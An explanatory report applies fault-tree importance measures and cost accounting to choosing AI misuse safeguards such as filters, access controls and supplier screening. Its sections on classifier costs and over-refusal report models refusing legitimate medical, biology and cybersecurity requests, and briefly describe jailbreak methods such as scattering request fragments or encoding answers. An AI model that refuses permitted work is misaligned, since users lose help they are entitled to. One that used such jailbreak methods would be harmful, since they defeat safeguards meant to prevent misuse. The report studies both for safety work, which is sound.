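# Combining importance measures with cost to choose portfolios of AI safeguards

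## How importance measures score safeguards

An importance measure is a score for how much one event matters to the probability of a harm. Reliability engineers use these scores on spacecraft and nuclear plants, which have too many parts that can fail for anyone to attend to all of them at once. AI companies and the regulators who oversee them have a smaller version of the same problem. They can strengthen a filter, tighten the rules on who gets access, or press for checks further down the line, but they can't pay for everything. An importance measure shows which events most affect the probability of the harm, but it doesn't include what an improvement costs in money, staff or lost usefulness to legitimate users. Choosing a good set of safeguards therefore requires combining the scores with the costs.

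A safeguard is any measure, inside or outside the AI system, that makes harm through the system less likely. One kind is a filter, which is software that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Another is an access control, which limits who can use a capability, perhaps by checking identities. In supplier screening, which happens outside the AI system, a company that sells a controlled material checks the buyer before shipping. A misuse attempt is an attempt to do harm with the system's help. A safeguard's failure probability is the chance that it does not stop a misuse attempt that reaches it, so a filter with a failure probability of 0.10 lets through one in ten of the attempts that reach it. A lower failure probability is better. Many reliability textbooks use the opposite number, the chance that a part functions.

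### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

To score a safeguard, an analyst first needs a model of how the harm comes about. The usual one is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks the harm down into the events that together cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual written for NASA, describes how to build one. The analyst starts from the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and identifies what could cause it, then what could cause those causes, until reaching events simple enough that they need no further breakdown, called basic events. Gates connect the levels of the tree. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does.

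If the basic events are independent, the output probability of an AND gate is the product of its input probabilities. The output probability of an OR gate is one minus the product of the probabilities that each input does not occur. Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues (2019) state both rules and check them by machine proof in *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving*.

Here is an example, invented from start to finish, numbers included. A misuser wants to make something dangerous and needs two things, technical help and a controlled material. The help can come from a developer's AI system, if both the filter and the access control fail. It can also come from an outside model, meaning one that the developer does not run. The material comes from a supplier, if the supplier's screening fails. So there are four basic events:

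- F, the filter fails: 0.10
- A, the access control fails: 0.30
- O, the misuser gets the same help from an outside model: 0.05
- S, supplier screening fails: 0.20

The harm occurs if ((F AND A) OR O) AND S. Treating the four events as independent is a simplification, since an attacker who can beat the filter may well beat the access control too.

F and A both occur with probability 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. The misuser gets help by at least one of the two routes with probability 1 − (0.97 × 0.95) = 0.0785. Multiplying by 0.20 for the supplier gives 0.0157, so about 16 in every thousand misuse attempts end in the harm.

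The same tree yields a list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the harm, but would not be enough if any one event were removed. The invented example has two, {F, A, S} with probability 0.006 and {O, S} with probability 0.010. Their sum is 0.016, slightly more than the true 0.0157, because it double-counts the 0.0003 probability that all four events occur in the same attempt. Stamatelatos and his co-authors call this sum the rare event approximation and consider it accurate when the basic probabilities are below about 0.1. Two of the four probabilities here are higher, but the error is still only about 2 percent.

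S is in both cut sets, so every route to the harm runs through the supplier. The filter and the access control together guard only one of the two routes. This can be hard to see in the diagram.

That conclusion is only as reliable as the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst judged realistic. If misusers could also steal the material, there would be two more cut sets, one for each way of getting help, with the theft in place of S, and supplier screening would matter less than it does in this tree. The events are also all-or-nothing, so a filter that lets half of a dangerous answer through has to count as either a failure or a success.

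### Birnbaum importance

Suppose everything in the tree stays fixed except the probability of one event, which the analyst slides from 0 to 1. The harm's probability then moves along a straight line. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides for a reliability textbook, derives this by splitting the calculation into the case where the part works and the case where it does not. Write P for the harm's probability, P₀ for its value if the event never occurs, P₁ for its value if the event is certain, and q for the event's own probability. Then

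P = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀) × q

Birnbaum importance is the slope of that line:

Birnbaum importance = P₁ − P₀

The statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed this measure in 1969. *Generalized integrated importance measure for system performance evaluation* (Dui, Chen and Wu, 2017) credits his work as the origin of the field. For the filter in the invented example, P₁ is 0.067 and P₀ is 0.010, so the score is 0.057. Lowering the filter's failure probability by one percentage point therefore lowers the probability of the harm by 0.00057. The relationship is linear, so this rate holds for changes of any size, as long as no other event's probability changes.

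Birnbaum importance is also the probability that an event is critical, which may be a more intuitive way to read it. An event is critical when, given the state of everything else, the harm depends on that event alone. The filter is critical when the access control has failed, no outside model has helped, and supplier screening has failed, which has probability 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.057. For the access control, the probability is 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.019. Supplier screening is critical whenever the misuser has found help somewhere, which has probability 0.0785.

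None of these products includes the event's own probability, so a safeguard's Birnbaum score depends on where it sits and how good the other safeguards are. When two safeguards back each other up, the stronger one scores higher because its partner fails more often. The filter fails with probability 0.10 and the access control with probability 0.30, so the filter scores three times as high. Rausand concludes that to improve such a pair, one should improve the stronger part. A one-point reduction in failure probability does reduce risk more there, but it may also be much harder to achieve from 0.10 than from 0.30, so this may not be good advice.

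Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, describe structural importance, which uses only an event's position in the system. It can therefore be used when the probabilities are unknown, which is not unusual for AI safeguards. The analyst can count the combinations of the other events in which a given event is critical. In the invented example, there are eight combinations for each event. F is critical in one, A in one, O in three and S in five, so this measure ranks the supplier well ahead and ties the filter with the access control.

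### Fussell-Vesely importance, risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth

The other three measures in common use express an event's importance relative to the present level of risk.

Fussell-Vesely importance looks backwards from a harm that has already happened. It is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the harm has occurred:

Fussell-Vesely importance = P(some cut set containing the event occurs) / P

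For the filter, this share is 0.006 / 0.0157, or 0.38. In 38 of every 100 harms, the filter, the access control and the supplier's screening had all failed. The access control has the same score because it shares the filter's only cut set. The outside model scores 0.64, and supplier screening scores 1. These shares overlap and do not add up to one, so dividing a budget in proportion to them would be a mistake. Looking back from a harm suits diagnosis, which Huseby and Dahl's *STK3405* lecture slides from the University of Oslo list as one of two uses for importance measures, along with choosing what to improve.

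Rausand cautions that the literature does not define these measures consistently. For example, Ahmad and colleagues use the name Fussell-Vesely for a slightly different quantity, the proportional fall in risk if the part never fails, which Rausand lists separately as criticality importance. That version gives the filter 0.36 instead of 0.38. The difference comes from the few harms in which the misuser had help from both sources, so a working filter would not have prevented them.

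Risk reduction worth (RRW) compares the present risk with the risk if the event never occurred:

RRW = P / P₀

With a perfect filter, the harm's probability would fall from 0.0157 to 0.010, so the filter's RRW is 1.57. An RRW of 1 would mean that perfecting the safeguard did not reduce the harm's probability. The difference P − P₀ is often easier to work with, and it equals the Birnbaum importance times the event's own probability: 0.057 × 0.10 = 0.0057. Both measures give the most that improving the filter could achieve. No improvement can lower the harm's probability by more than 0.0057, because even a perfect filter leaves the risk from the outside model unchanged.

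Risk achievement worth (RAW) goes in the other direction and compares the risk if the event were certain with the present risk:

RAW = P₁ / P

If the filter stopped working completely, for example because someone published a trick that always defeats it, the probability of the harm would rise to 0.067, 4.3 times its present level. The ratio is 1.8 for the access control and 5.0 for supplier screening.

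In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a 1983 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Davis and colleagues recommend risk reduction worth (RRW) for deciding which features to improve, and risk achievement worth (RAW) for deciding which existing features most need maintenance and assurance. For AI, RRW can help decide where to build safeguards, and RAW can help decide which existing ones to monitor.

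All the scores for the invented example, rounded:

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fall in P if it never occurs | Fussell-Vesely | RRW | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, filter fails | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.0057 | 0.38 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| A, access control fails | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.0057 | 0.38 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| O, outside model helps | 0.05 | 0.194 | 0.0097 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| S, supplier screening fails | 0.20 | 0.0785 | 0.0157 | 1.00 | infinite | 5.0 |

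The infinite entry is a division by zero. With perfect supplier screening the harm cannot happen at all, so P₀ is 0.

### Where the measures disagree

How two safeguards rank depends on the change being considered, and each importance measure is based on a particular change. The filter and the access control tie on Fussell-Vesely, on RRW and on the plain fall in risk, because perfecting either one closes the same route and leaves the same risk of 0.010. The filter scores three times as high on Birnbaum importance and more than twice as high on RAW. Cutting the filter's failure probability by five percentage points would reduce risk by 0.00285, while the same cut to the access control's would reduce it by 0.00095. Halving either failure probability would reduce risk by 0.00285, because the access control's larger step, from 0.30 to 0.15 rather than from 0.10 to 0.05, offsets its lower Birnbaum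 importance.

Published analyses also show that an engineer's priorities can depend heavily on which importance measure they use. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) builds a fault tree for an illustrative automated-driving system in which two sensors, each with its own recognition software, check each other. It scores four conditions that can make the sensors miss an object. Dense traffic ranks last of the four on Birnbaum importance but ties for first with the object's distance on risk reduction worth. Both have infinite risk reduction worth because, in that tree, removing either condition makes a miss impossible.

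Nuclear regulators met this problem long before anyone applied the method to machine learning. Operators in the United States sorted plant components into classes of importance by setting thresholds on the scores. In some applications, a component was highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely score was above 0.005 and its RAW above 2, or if Fussell-Vesely alone was above 0.1, or RAW alone above 100. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the Commission's chairman, called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and objected that nobody knew how the choice of thresholds related to the actual risk of an accident. Every event in the invented example has a Fussell-Vesely score well above 0.1, so the rule would put all four in the top class and would not help a developer choose between them.

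Errors in the probabilities also carry over into the scores. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, fewer than a fifth of the basic events in many past fault trees accounted for more than 90 percent of the risk, and scores fell into groups that differed by orders of magnitude, so rough data did little harm. Rough data matters more in the invented example, which has only four events with scores close together. If the access control's true failure probability were 0.10 instead of 0.30, the threefold gap between it and the filter would vanish. Birnbaum importance can also guide data collection. Rausand recommends computing it from rough estimates, then collecting better data on the events that score highest. In the example, that event is the outside model. An error of one percentage point in its probability changes the calculated probability of the top event by 0.0019, ten times as much as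 the same error for the access control. A developer that measured only its own defences would miss the outside model, because it is the only one of the four events that does not describe a safeguard.

### From scoring an event to buying an upgrade

Importance scores describe events, but developers buy upgrades, each of which lowers a safeguard's failure probability by a stated amount at a stated cost. Rausand's credible improvement potential replaces a part with the best one available, instead of an imaginary perfect one, and recalculates the system's reliability. This gives the size of the change but not its cost. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made a similar point when it advised that decisions are best made by calculating how each option changes the overall risk, and that importance scores are for cases where this is hard to calculate.

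Neither step accounts for cost. Supplier screening scores highest of the three safeguards on every measure in the table, but a developer does not run it and may be unable to improve it, however much it spends. An upgrade to the filter can remove at most 0.0057, whether it takes one engineer a week or turns away a third of the people with good reasons to ask.

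## What AI safeguards cost, in money and in lost usefulness

The cost of upgrading a safeguard is everything people give up so that it fails less often. The developer pays for some of this, such as salaries and computing time. Other people bear the rest, such as a doctor whose question a filter blocks or a supplier whose staff have to check more orders. A developer that counts only its own spending will tend to favour safeguards that shift costs to others.

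Building a safeguard means designing it, training it and paying people to attack it before release. Running it takes computing time on every request, and reviewers to read what it flags. Safeguards can delay a whole product if the developer won't release it until they are ready, or a single request while a check runs. They can also block or decline legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. Identity checks take up honest users' time, and some users will give up, particularly those with no employer or university to vouch for them. A developer can count the applicants it rejects, but it never hears from people who see the form and leave. Users lose privacy when the developer keeps their conversations to search them for misuse. Safeguards can also harm third parties, such as a patient whose doctor is refused an answer.

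| Cost | Who mainly bears it | One-off or running |
|---|---|---|
| Building and testing | Developer | One-off, until attackers find a way round |
| Computing time and reviewers | Developer, then customers through prices | Running |
| Delayed release | Would-be users, and the developer in lost sales | One-off |
| Over-refusal | Legitimate users | Running |
| Identity checks | Honest applicants, and the staff who check them | One-off per user, plus renewals |
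| Lost privacy | Users and their clients | Running |
| Effects on third parties | Suppliers, patients, owners of attacked computers | Mostly running |

To compare a one-off cost with a running one, an analyst can spread the first over the safeguard's useful life:

Cost per year = one-off cost / years of useful life + running cost per year

A safeguard's useful life may be short. If attackers defeat a filter within a year and the developer has to retrain it, the cost of building it is in effect a recurring cost.

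Spending money can sometimes reduce a safeguard's other drawbacks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. This rule overrode earlier contracts that had promised no retention, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Some organisations that test models then withheld their private test questions, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported, so the public got less independent evidence about the model. By September Anthropic was introducing safeguards for business customers that it says can protect privacy as well as zero retention would while still letting it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If that is right, spending on engineering has restored some of the lost privacy.

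### Measured costs of a filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones, using artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. They defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percent.

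*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the older design, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The researchers began by attacking the older design. They found that attackers could scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer in code words. Their first fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but needed 50 percent more computing than the two older classifiers.

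The next version cut this cost by using two stages. A small classifier, about a third the size of the full one, read every exchange and passed the suspicious tenth to the full one. If the full classifier costs 1 per exchange, the two stages together cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small one accounts for 77 percent of that, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report. The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity. The probe costs almost nothing because the model already computes that activity to answer. It passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the full classifier.

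| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A value of 3.5 on this scale, applied to the first version's 23.7 percent, comes to a little under 1 percent extra computing, in line with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 percent. This is a large reduction, and the robustness results give no sign that it weakened protection.

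The evidence that protection improved is weaker. Red-teamers, people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious jailbreak, an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. At the older pair's rate they would have found about 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The questions and the rules for paying red-teamers also changed between rounds.

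The final version refused 0.05 percent of queries, or 500 in every million. An earlier paper reported a rate of 0.38 percent for the first version, or 3,800 in a million, but when Cunningham and colleagues ran that design themselves, it refused 0.073 percent, or 730 in a million. By their measurements the new system refuses about a third fewer queries, whereas Anthropic reports a drop of 87 percent, measured from the 0.38 percent rate. Anthropic also describes the 0.05 percent as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the 500 may be real misuse, so the system wrongly blocks at most 500 queries in a million.

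Cunningham and colleagues measured this rate in December 2025 through a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. This method shows how often the filter would trigger, but not how users would react. The rate also leaves out the time people spend reviewing flagged exchanges. If each review took five minutes (an assumption for illustration), 500 flags would take about 42 hours.

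### Why an average hides concentrated losses

A low average block rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard blocks 500 of a million exchanges, that 2,000 of the million come from working biologists, and that all 500 blocks fall on them. A quarter of the biologists' requests would fail, but the average would still be 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues saw signs of this. They set their classifiers to each refuse 0.1 percent of a general collection of conversations, and the linear probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

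The gap was much wider for Claude Fable 5. Its filters cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and when one triggers, the system can hand the request to a weaker model. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, CMOtech UK reported. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave the model 6,845 questions from eight medical question sets, and it refused 1,945 of them, or 28 percent (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*).

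Refusal rates varied even within medicine. Fable 5 refused none of the questions in two sets of radiology images, 17.4 percent of a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and 41.5 percent of a set of tissue images. The rate was highest on RareBench, where the model has to name the ten most likely rare diseases from a list of a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that their wording, which cast the model as an assistant to a specialist, might be the cause. They asked the refused questions again in neutral terms, and the model still refused 90.7 percent. Refusal rates were highest in a group of cases that were mostly inherited metabolic disorders of childhood.

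Few of these questions looked dangerous, and many were easy. Fable 5 missed 258 of the licensing-exam questions, mostly by refusing, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. The test is limited because it ran each question once, did not let the model reason at length first, and predates an August change to the biology filter. Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside whether the filter caused the refusals, because refusals on this scale did not match its published purpose. Anthropic's later *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes that explanation more likely, since it says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

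Older models show a similar pattern in security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker uses them, and 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no requests to analyse logs. The three models all date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study also counted vague, generic answers as refusals, which raises the figures.

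When students said they were on the defending team or had permission, the models refused 21.8 percent of requests, compared with 11.6 percent otherwise. Removing the statement from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7 percent. A possible reason is that attackers make the same claims, so a model may learn to treat them as a warning sign. Honest users then get no benefit from explaining themselves unless access controls include a way to check the explanation, which adds costs.

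Safeguards that slow defenders also leave the owners of the computers under attack more exposed, while an attacker with an unrestricted model is not slowed. Refusals may be a bigger problem for unsupervised software agents than for people, since a person can rephrase the request and an agent may fail at the task.

### Refusing or handing over

A false block does less harm if the user still gets a useful answer. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's own apps by default send a request blocked by Fable 5's filters to a weaker Opus model and notify the user. Customers who connect their own software through the programming interface get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. That probably explains why Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the interface, saw no switch to another model in their 1,945 refusals.

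The licensing-exam results allow a rough estimate of how much Fable 5's score would have risen if it had handed the questions it refused to a fallback model. It scored 79.7 percent with refusals counted as wrong, having refused 222 questions and got 36 others wrong. The other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, all answered 215 of these 258 questions correctly. At most 36 of those 215 were questions Fable 5 had answered wrong, so Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 179 of the refused ones correctly. Handing over the refused questions would therefore have raised the score by about 14 points or more, to at least 93.8 percent.

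Handing requests to a weaker model preserves much less usefulness for people who need the stronger model's particular abilities. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the filters detect these tasks and pass them to Opus 4.8. Security professionals therefore gain little from the newer model in that part of their job. Anthropic also does not currently recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

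False blocks can also cost users money. If the biology filter stops a request before the answer begins, the company still bills for the request and charges separately for the Opus answer. It says that billing for blocked requests helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. It doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity filter stops before the answer begins.

When a filter hands a misuser's request to a weaker model, the misuser still gets that model's help. In a fault tree, the filter counts as having worked only if that help isn't enough to cause the harm. Otherwise the filter has failed, even though it triggered.

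### Refusals that a later safeguard cannot undo

Many companies build products on a model that another company, the provider, runs. They can add their own filter, but it sees only what the provider's safeguards let through. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, expresses the consequence as simple accounting. Write p for the share of legitimate requests the provider refuses, and d for the share of the remaining requests on which the later filter intervenes. The share of legitimate requests affected is then

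Total = p + (1 − p) × d

Since d cannot be negative, the total cannot fall below p, which Mahato calls the provider floor. On a public set of legitimate biology questions, the floor was 33.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 32.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini. If a company built on Opus 4.8 and added a filter that stopped 5 percent of the remaining requests, 36.4 percent of all requests would be affected. Removing the filter would only lower that to 33.1 percent.

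Mahato compared these floors with a legitimate-access budget, a limit on the share of legitimate requests that safeguards may affect. Refusals, warnings and partial deletions all counted towards the limit. At the study's limit of 20 percent, no setting of any later filter could make either Claude route acceptable.

The exact floors are less certain than the principle. They come from an exploratory part of the study, and several human reviewers still need to check the labels that mark the questions as legitimate. A company's floor may also change after it is measured, because providers change their safeguards. In *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on prompts a model should refuse rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent after its provider changed the safeguards.

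Benefits should be counted the same way. In a later part of the study, two of Mahato's six combinations of model and filter met the 20 percent limit on ordinary biology tasks and also separated risky requests from harmless ones. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. With the provider's refusals alone, the intervention rate was 55.3 percentage points higher on risky prompts than on harmless ones. One added filter left that gap unchanged, and the other narrowed it by 4.3 points. A company that judged either filter by the final result would have credited it with protection that the provider already supplied. When pricing an upgrade, a company should count only the false blocks and the protection that the upgrade adds.

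### Choosing a filter's threshold

Most filters score each request and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The possible settings, called operating points, form a curve that pairs each share of harmful requests caught with a share of harmless requests blocked. Changing the threshold costs the developer almost no money, but lowering it makes the system less useful to legitimate users.

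The best setting depends on how common harmful requests are and what each kind of error costs. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, M the cost of missing one, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. If the filter catches a share c of harmful requests and blocks a share f of harmless ones, then

Expected cost per request = h × (1 − c) × M + (1 − h) × f × B

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that c rises by Δc and f by Δf. The change is worth making if the misses it prevents outweigh the false blocks it adds, which means

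Δc / Δf > ((1 − h) / h) × (B / M)

The left side is the slope of the filter's curve. If the curve is smooth and flattens as the filter gets stricter, the best threshold is where the two sides are equal. For a single request, the same rule is to block it if the probability that it is harmful exceeds B / (B + M).

In an invented case, one request in 100,000 is harmful and a miss does 50,000 times as much harm as a false block. The right side is then about 2, so the developer should lower the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false blocks comes with at least two more points of harmful requests caught. If the developer could raise the share of misuse attempts caught by the filter in the running example from 90 to 98 percent by moving the threshold alone, the change would be worthwhile as long as false blocks rose by less than 4 points.

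The fault tree helps to estimate M, the cost of the harm multiplied by the filter's Birnbaum importance. That importance is 0.057, the chance that the harm depends on the filter alone. If supplier screening improved from a failure probability of 0.20 to 0.15, M would fall by a quarter and the best threshold would be somewhat more lenient. Estimating h is much harder because successful misuse often looks like ordinary work. If harmful requests are ten times rarer than the developer thinks, the filter has to catch ten times as many percentage points of them for each percentage point of legitimate requests it blocks.

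A single threshold for everybody ignores differences in h between groups. Verified researchers probably include fewer misusers than the general public, so the rule gives them a more lenient setting. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists that gives approved users more permissive safeguards for biology-related work. This kind of access control requires some effort from applicants, but it can restore usefulness that the filter took away.

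The curve also depends on which harmless requests the developer tests. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained linear probes on five open models and set each threshold to catch about 95 percent of harmful requests. On a broad mixture of requests, the probes separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in similar wording. At the same thresholds, the probes caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones. They blocked few prompts in a general harmless set, so a developer who checked only that set would have missed the problem.

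New thresholds fitted to the paired requests did not solve the problem, and the average of the two error rates was still 23 to 33 percent. The results show why developers should measure false blocks on legitimate requests from the same field as the misuse, but they don't give an error rate for a commercial filter. These were small probes on open models, two of which had been altered to refuse less, and Schwarz had language models write the pairs, then reviewed them by hand.

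Better technology can let a filter catch more harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones. The Gemini 3.1 Pro update is an example, because *BioTIER* found that it had minimal impact on the prompts a model should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an example of a strict setting. It scored 96.4 percent on prompts a model should refuse but only 76.3 percent on prompts it should permit, where many of the other models scored about 20 points higher.

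Giving the filter better information can move the curve. In the tests reported in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), refusals depended on the surface wording of a request, so a task with flagged keywords might be refused while a hazard inside a protein structure file went unnoticed. Systems that could reason about the biology sometimes found threats that simpler filters had missed. That reasoning takes computing time, so a developer can spend money to reduce lost usefulness. A safeguard can also reduce usefulness without any benefit. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an added instruction, meant to make a model readier to refuse, that stopped no harmful requests but led the model to refuse 39 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8 when it had no defence. False blocks from several layers can also combine, but the total is not simply their sum.

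Developers can trade delay against over-refusal, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. It could have held the model back for weeks or months while it refined the biology filter. Instead it released the model with a very strict filter, so users in other fields got the model sooner but biologists got a less useful one. In August the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut biology handovers by about 85 percent in its own tests. Anthropic says the new filter is better at telling harmless requests from risky ones and still generally triggers on harmful ones. But the announcement includes no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy and how much from leniency.

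### A price or a ceiling

There are two common ways to account for lost usefulness when choosing safeguards. One is to put a price on each false block, multiply it by the number of false blocks, and add the result to the money cost. The other is to limit the share of legitimate requests that may fail and accept any safeguard that stays under that limit.

Pricing makes different costs comparable, but a uniform price per block understates the loss when blocks are concentrated in one group. At an invented price of one dollar each, the 500 blocks in a million exchanges cost 500 dollars, and Fable 5's 1,115 refusals on rare diseases cost 1,115 dollars. The second figure is far too low, because the tool had stopped working for almost a whole category of patients. People can often work around one refusal in a hundred requests, but at 99 in a hundred they effectively can't use the tool. The price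 per block should therefore rise with the share of a group's requests that the filter blocks, which requires the developer to count blocks and requests separately for each group. For extreme harms, M can be so large that the threshold rule favours blocking anything with even the slightest chance of being harmful.

A ceiling prevents that, and protects a group directly if the developer sets it for that group. But if the ceiling is 20 percent and the provider floor is 33.1 percent, no setting is acceptable. The method can't determine whether the protection is worth the extra 13 points, or whether switching to a model with no floor would be safer overall. A ceiling also gives no weight to false blocks below it. Mahato's procedure picks the lowest, and so the strictest, threshold that stays within the limit with high confidence. A developer who follows it may use most of the allowance even when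 the last few points of false blocks add very little safety.

The choice of test questions matters as much as their number. One of Mahato's two passing combinations affected 3.7 percent of ordinary biology tasks and the other affected none. On 104 new harmless questions, each paired with a risky one, they affected 40.4 and 29.8 percent, exceeding the 20 percent limit both had met on the ordinary tasks.

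Putting a price on lost usefulness works well for comparing upgrades, because a budget needs costs that add up. A ceiling works better for limiting how much usefulness any one group can lose, measured with test questions drawn from that group's real work. The invented example uses prices.

### Prices for the invented example

The developer in the invented example can buy three upgrades. The costs below are in arbitrary units and cover the same period, with one-off spending spread over it.

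| Upgrade | Failure probability | Money | Lost usefulness | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.10 to 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Access control | 0.30 to 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Supplier screening | 0.20 to 0.15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The filter upgrade is inexpensive because a stricter filter needs little extra computing, but it blocks more legitimate requests. Tighter access control requires paying staff to check identities, and a few honest users give up. Better supplier screening is expensive because it means changing how other companies work. Its lost usefulness is counted as zero because it doesn't affect the AI system's users, but this leaves out the supplier's honest customers, who may have to wait longer for their orders. The table adds up costs regardless of who bears them, and who should pay is a separate decision.

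The filter is the cheapest upgrade in money, but when lost usefulness is included, access control has a lower total cost, at 2 compared with 3. The filter's total assumes that it refuses blocked requests outright. If it sent them to a weaker model that kept half their value, its total would also be 2. But misusers would get the weaker model's help too, and the failure probability might rise above 0.02.

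## Risk reduction per unit of cost

An upgrade lowers one safeguard's failure probability and leaves every other event as it was. The harm's probability is linear in that one probability, so a single multiplication gives the effect of the upgrade. Write B for the safeguard's Birnbaum importance, and suppose the upgrade takes the failure probability from q down to q′. Then

P before = P₀ + B × q

P after = P₀ + B × q′

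Fall in P = B × (q − q′)

P₀, the risk that would remain with a perfect safeguard, appears in both lines and cancels. The result is exact if the basic events are independent. If a better filter mostly stops clumsy attempts that the access control would have stopped anyway, risk will fall by less than the formula gives.

Dividing by the cost of the upgrade gives the ratio:

Risk reduction per unit of cost = B × (q − q′) / cost

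For the three upgrades in the invented example, with the invented prices from the previous section, the figures are:

| Upgrade | Birnbaum importance | Cut in failure probability | Fall in P | Fall per unit of money | Fall per unit of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.00456 | 0.00456 | 0.00152 |
| Access control | 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.0038 | 0.00253 | 0.0019 |
| Supplier screening | 0.0785 | 0.05 | 0.003925 | 0.00079 | 0.00079 |

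The filter upgrade reduces harms the most, from about 16 to about 11 per thousand misuse attempts. Supplier screening has the highest Birnbaum importance of the three safeguards, but upgrading it reduces risk the least per unit of cost, because spending 5 units lowers its failure probability by only five percentage points.

### Lost usefulness reverses the order

When cost includes only money, the filter has the highest ratio of risk reduction to cost, 1.8 times that of access control. When cost also includes lost usefulness, access control has the highest ratio, 25 percent above the filter's. The risk reductions are the same in both columns, but counting lost usefulness triples the filter's cost and raises that of access control by only a third.

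*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, recommends testing a choice by finding its switching value, the point at which a change in one assumption would make another option more attractive. In the invented example, the switching value for the price of lost usefulness is about 57 percent of the assumed price, below which the filter leads again. The access control upgrade also loses its lead if it reduces the failure probability only to 0.14 instead of the promised 0.10.

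Handing blocked requests to a weaker model, the variant priced at the end of the previous section, can also change the ranking. At a total cost of 2, the filter's ratio would rise to 0.00228 if its failure probability stayed at 0.02, putting it ahead of access control. It would stay ahead as long as its failure probability was below about 0.033.

More basically, a ratio that counts only money ignores the effect on users. Lowering a filter's threshold costs almost no money, so even a small gain in misuse caught produces a very large ratio. A developer that ranked its options this way would tighten the filter before doing anything else.

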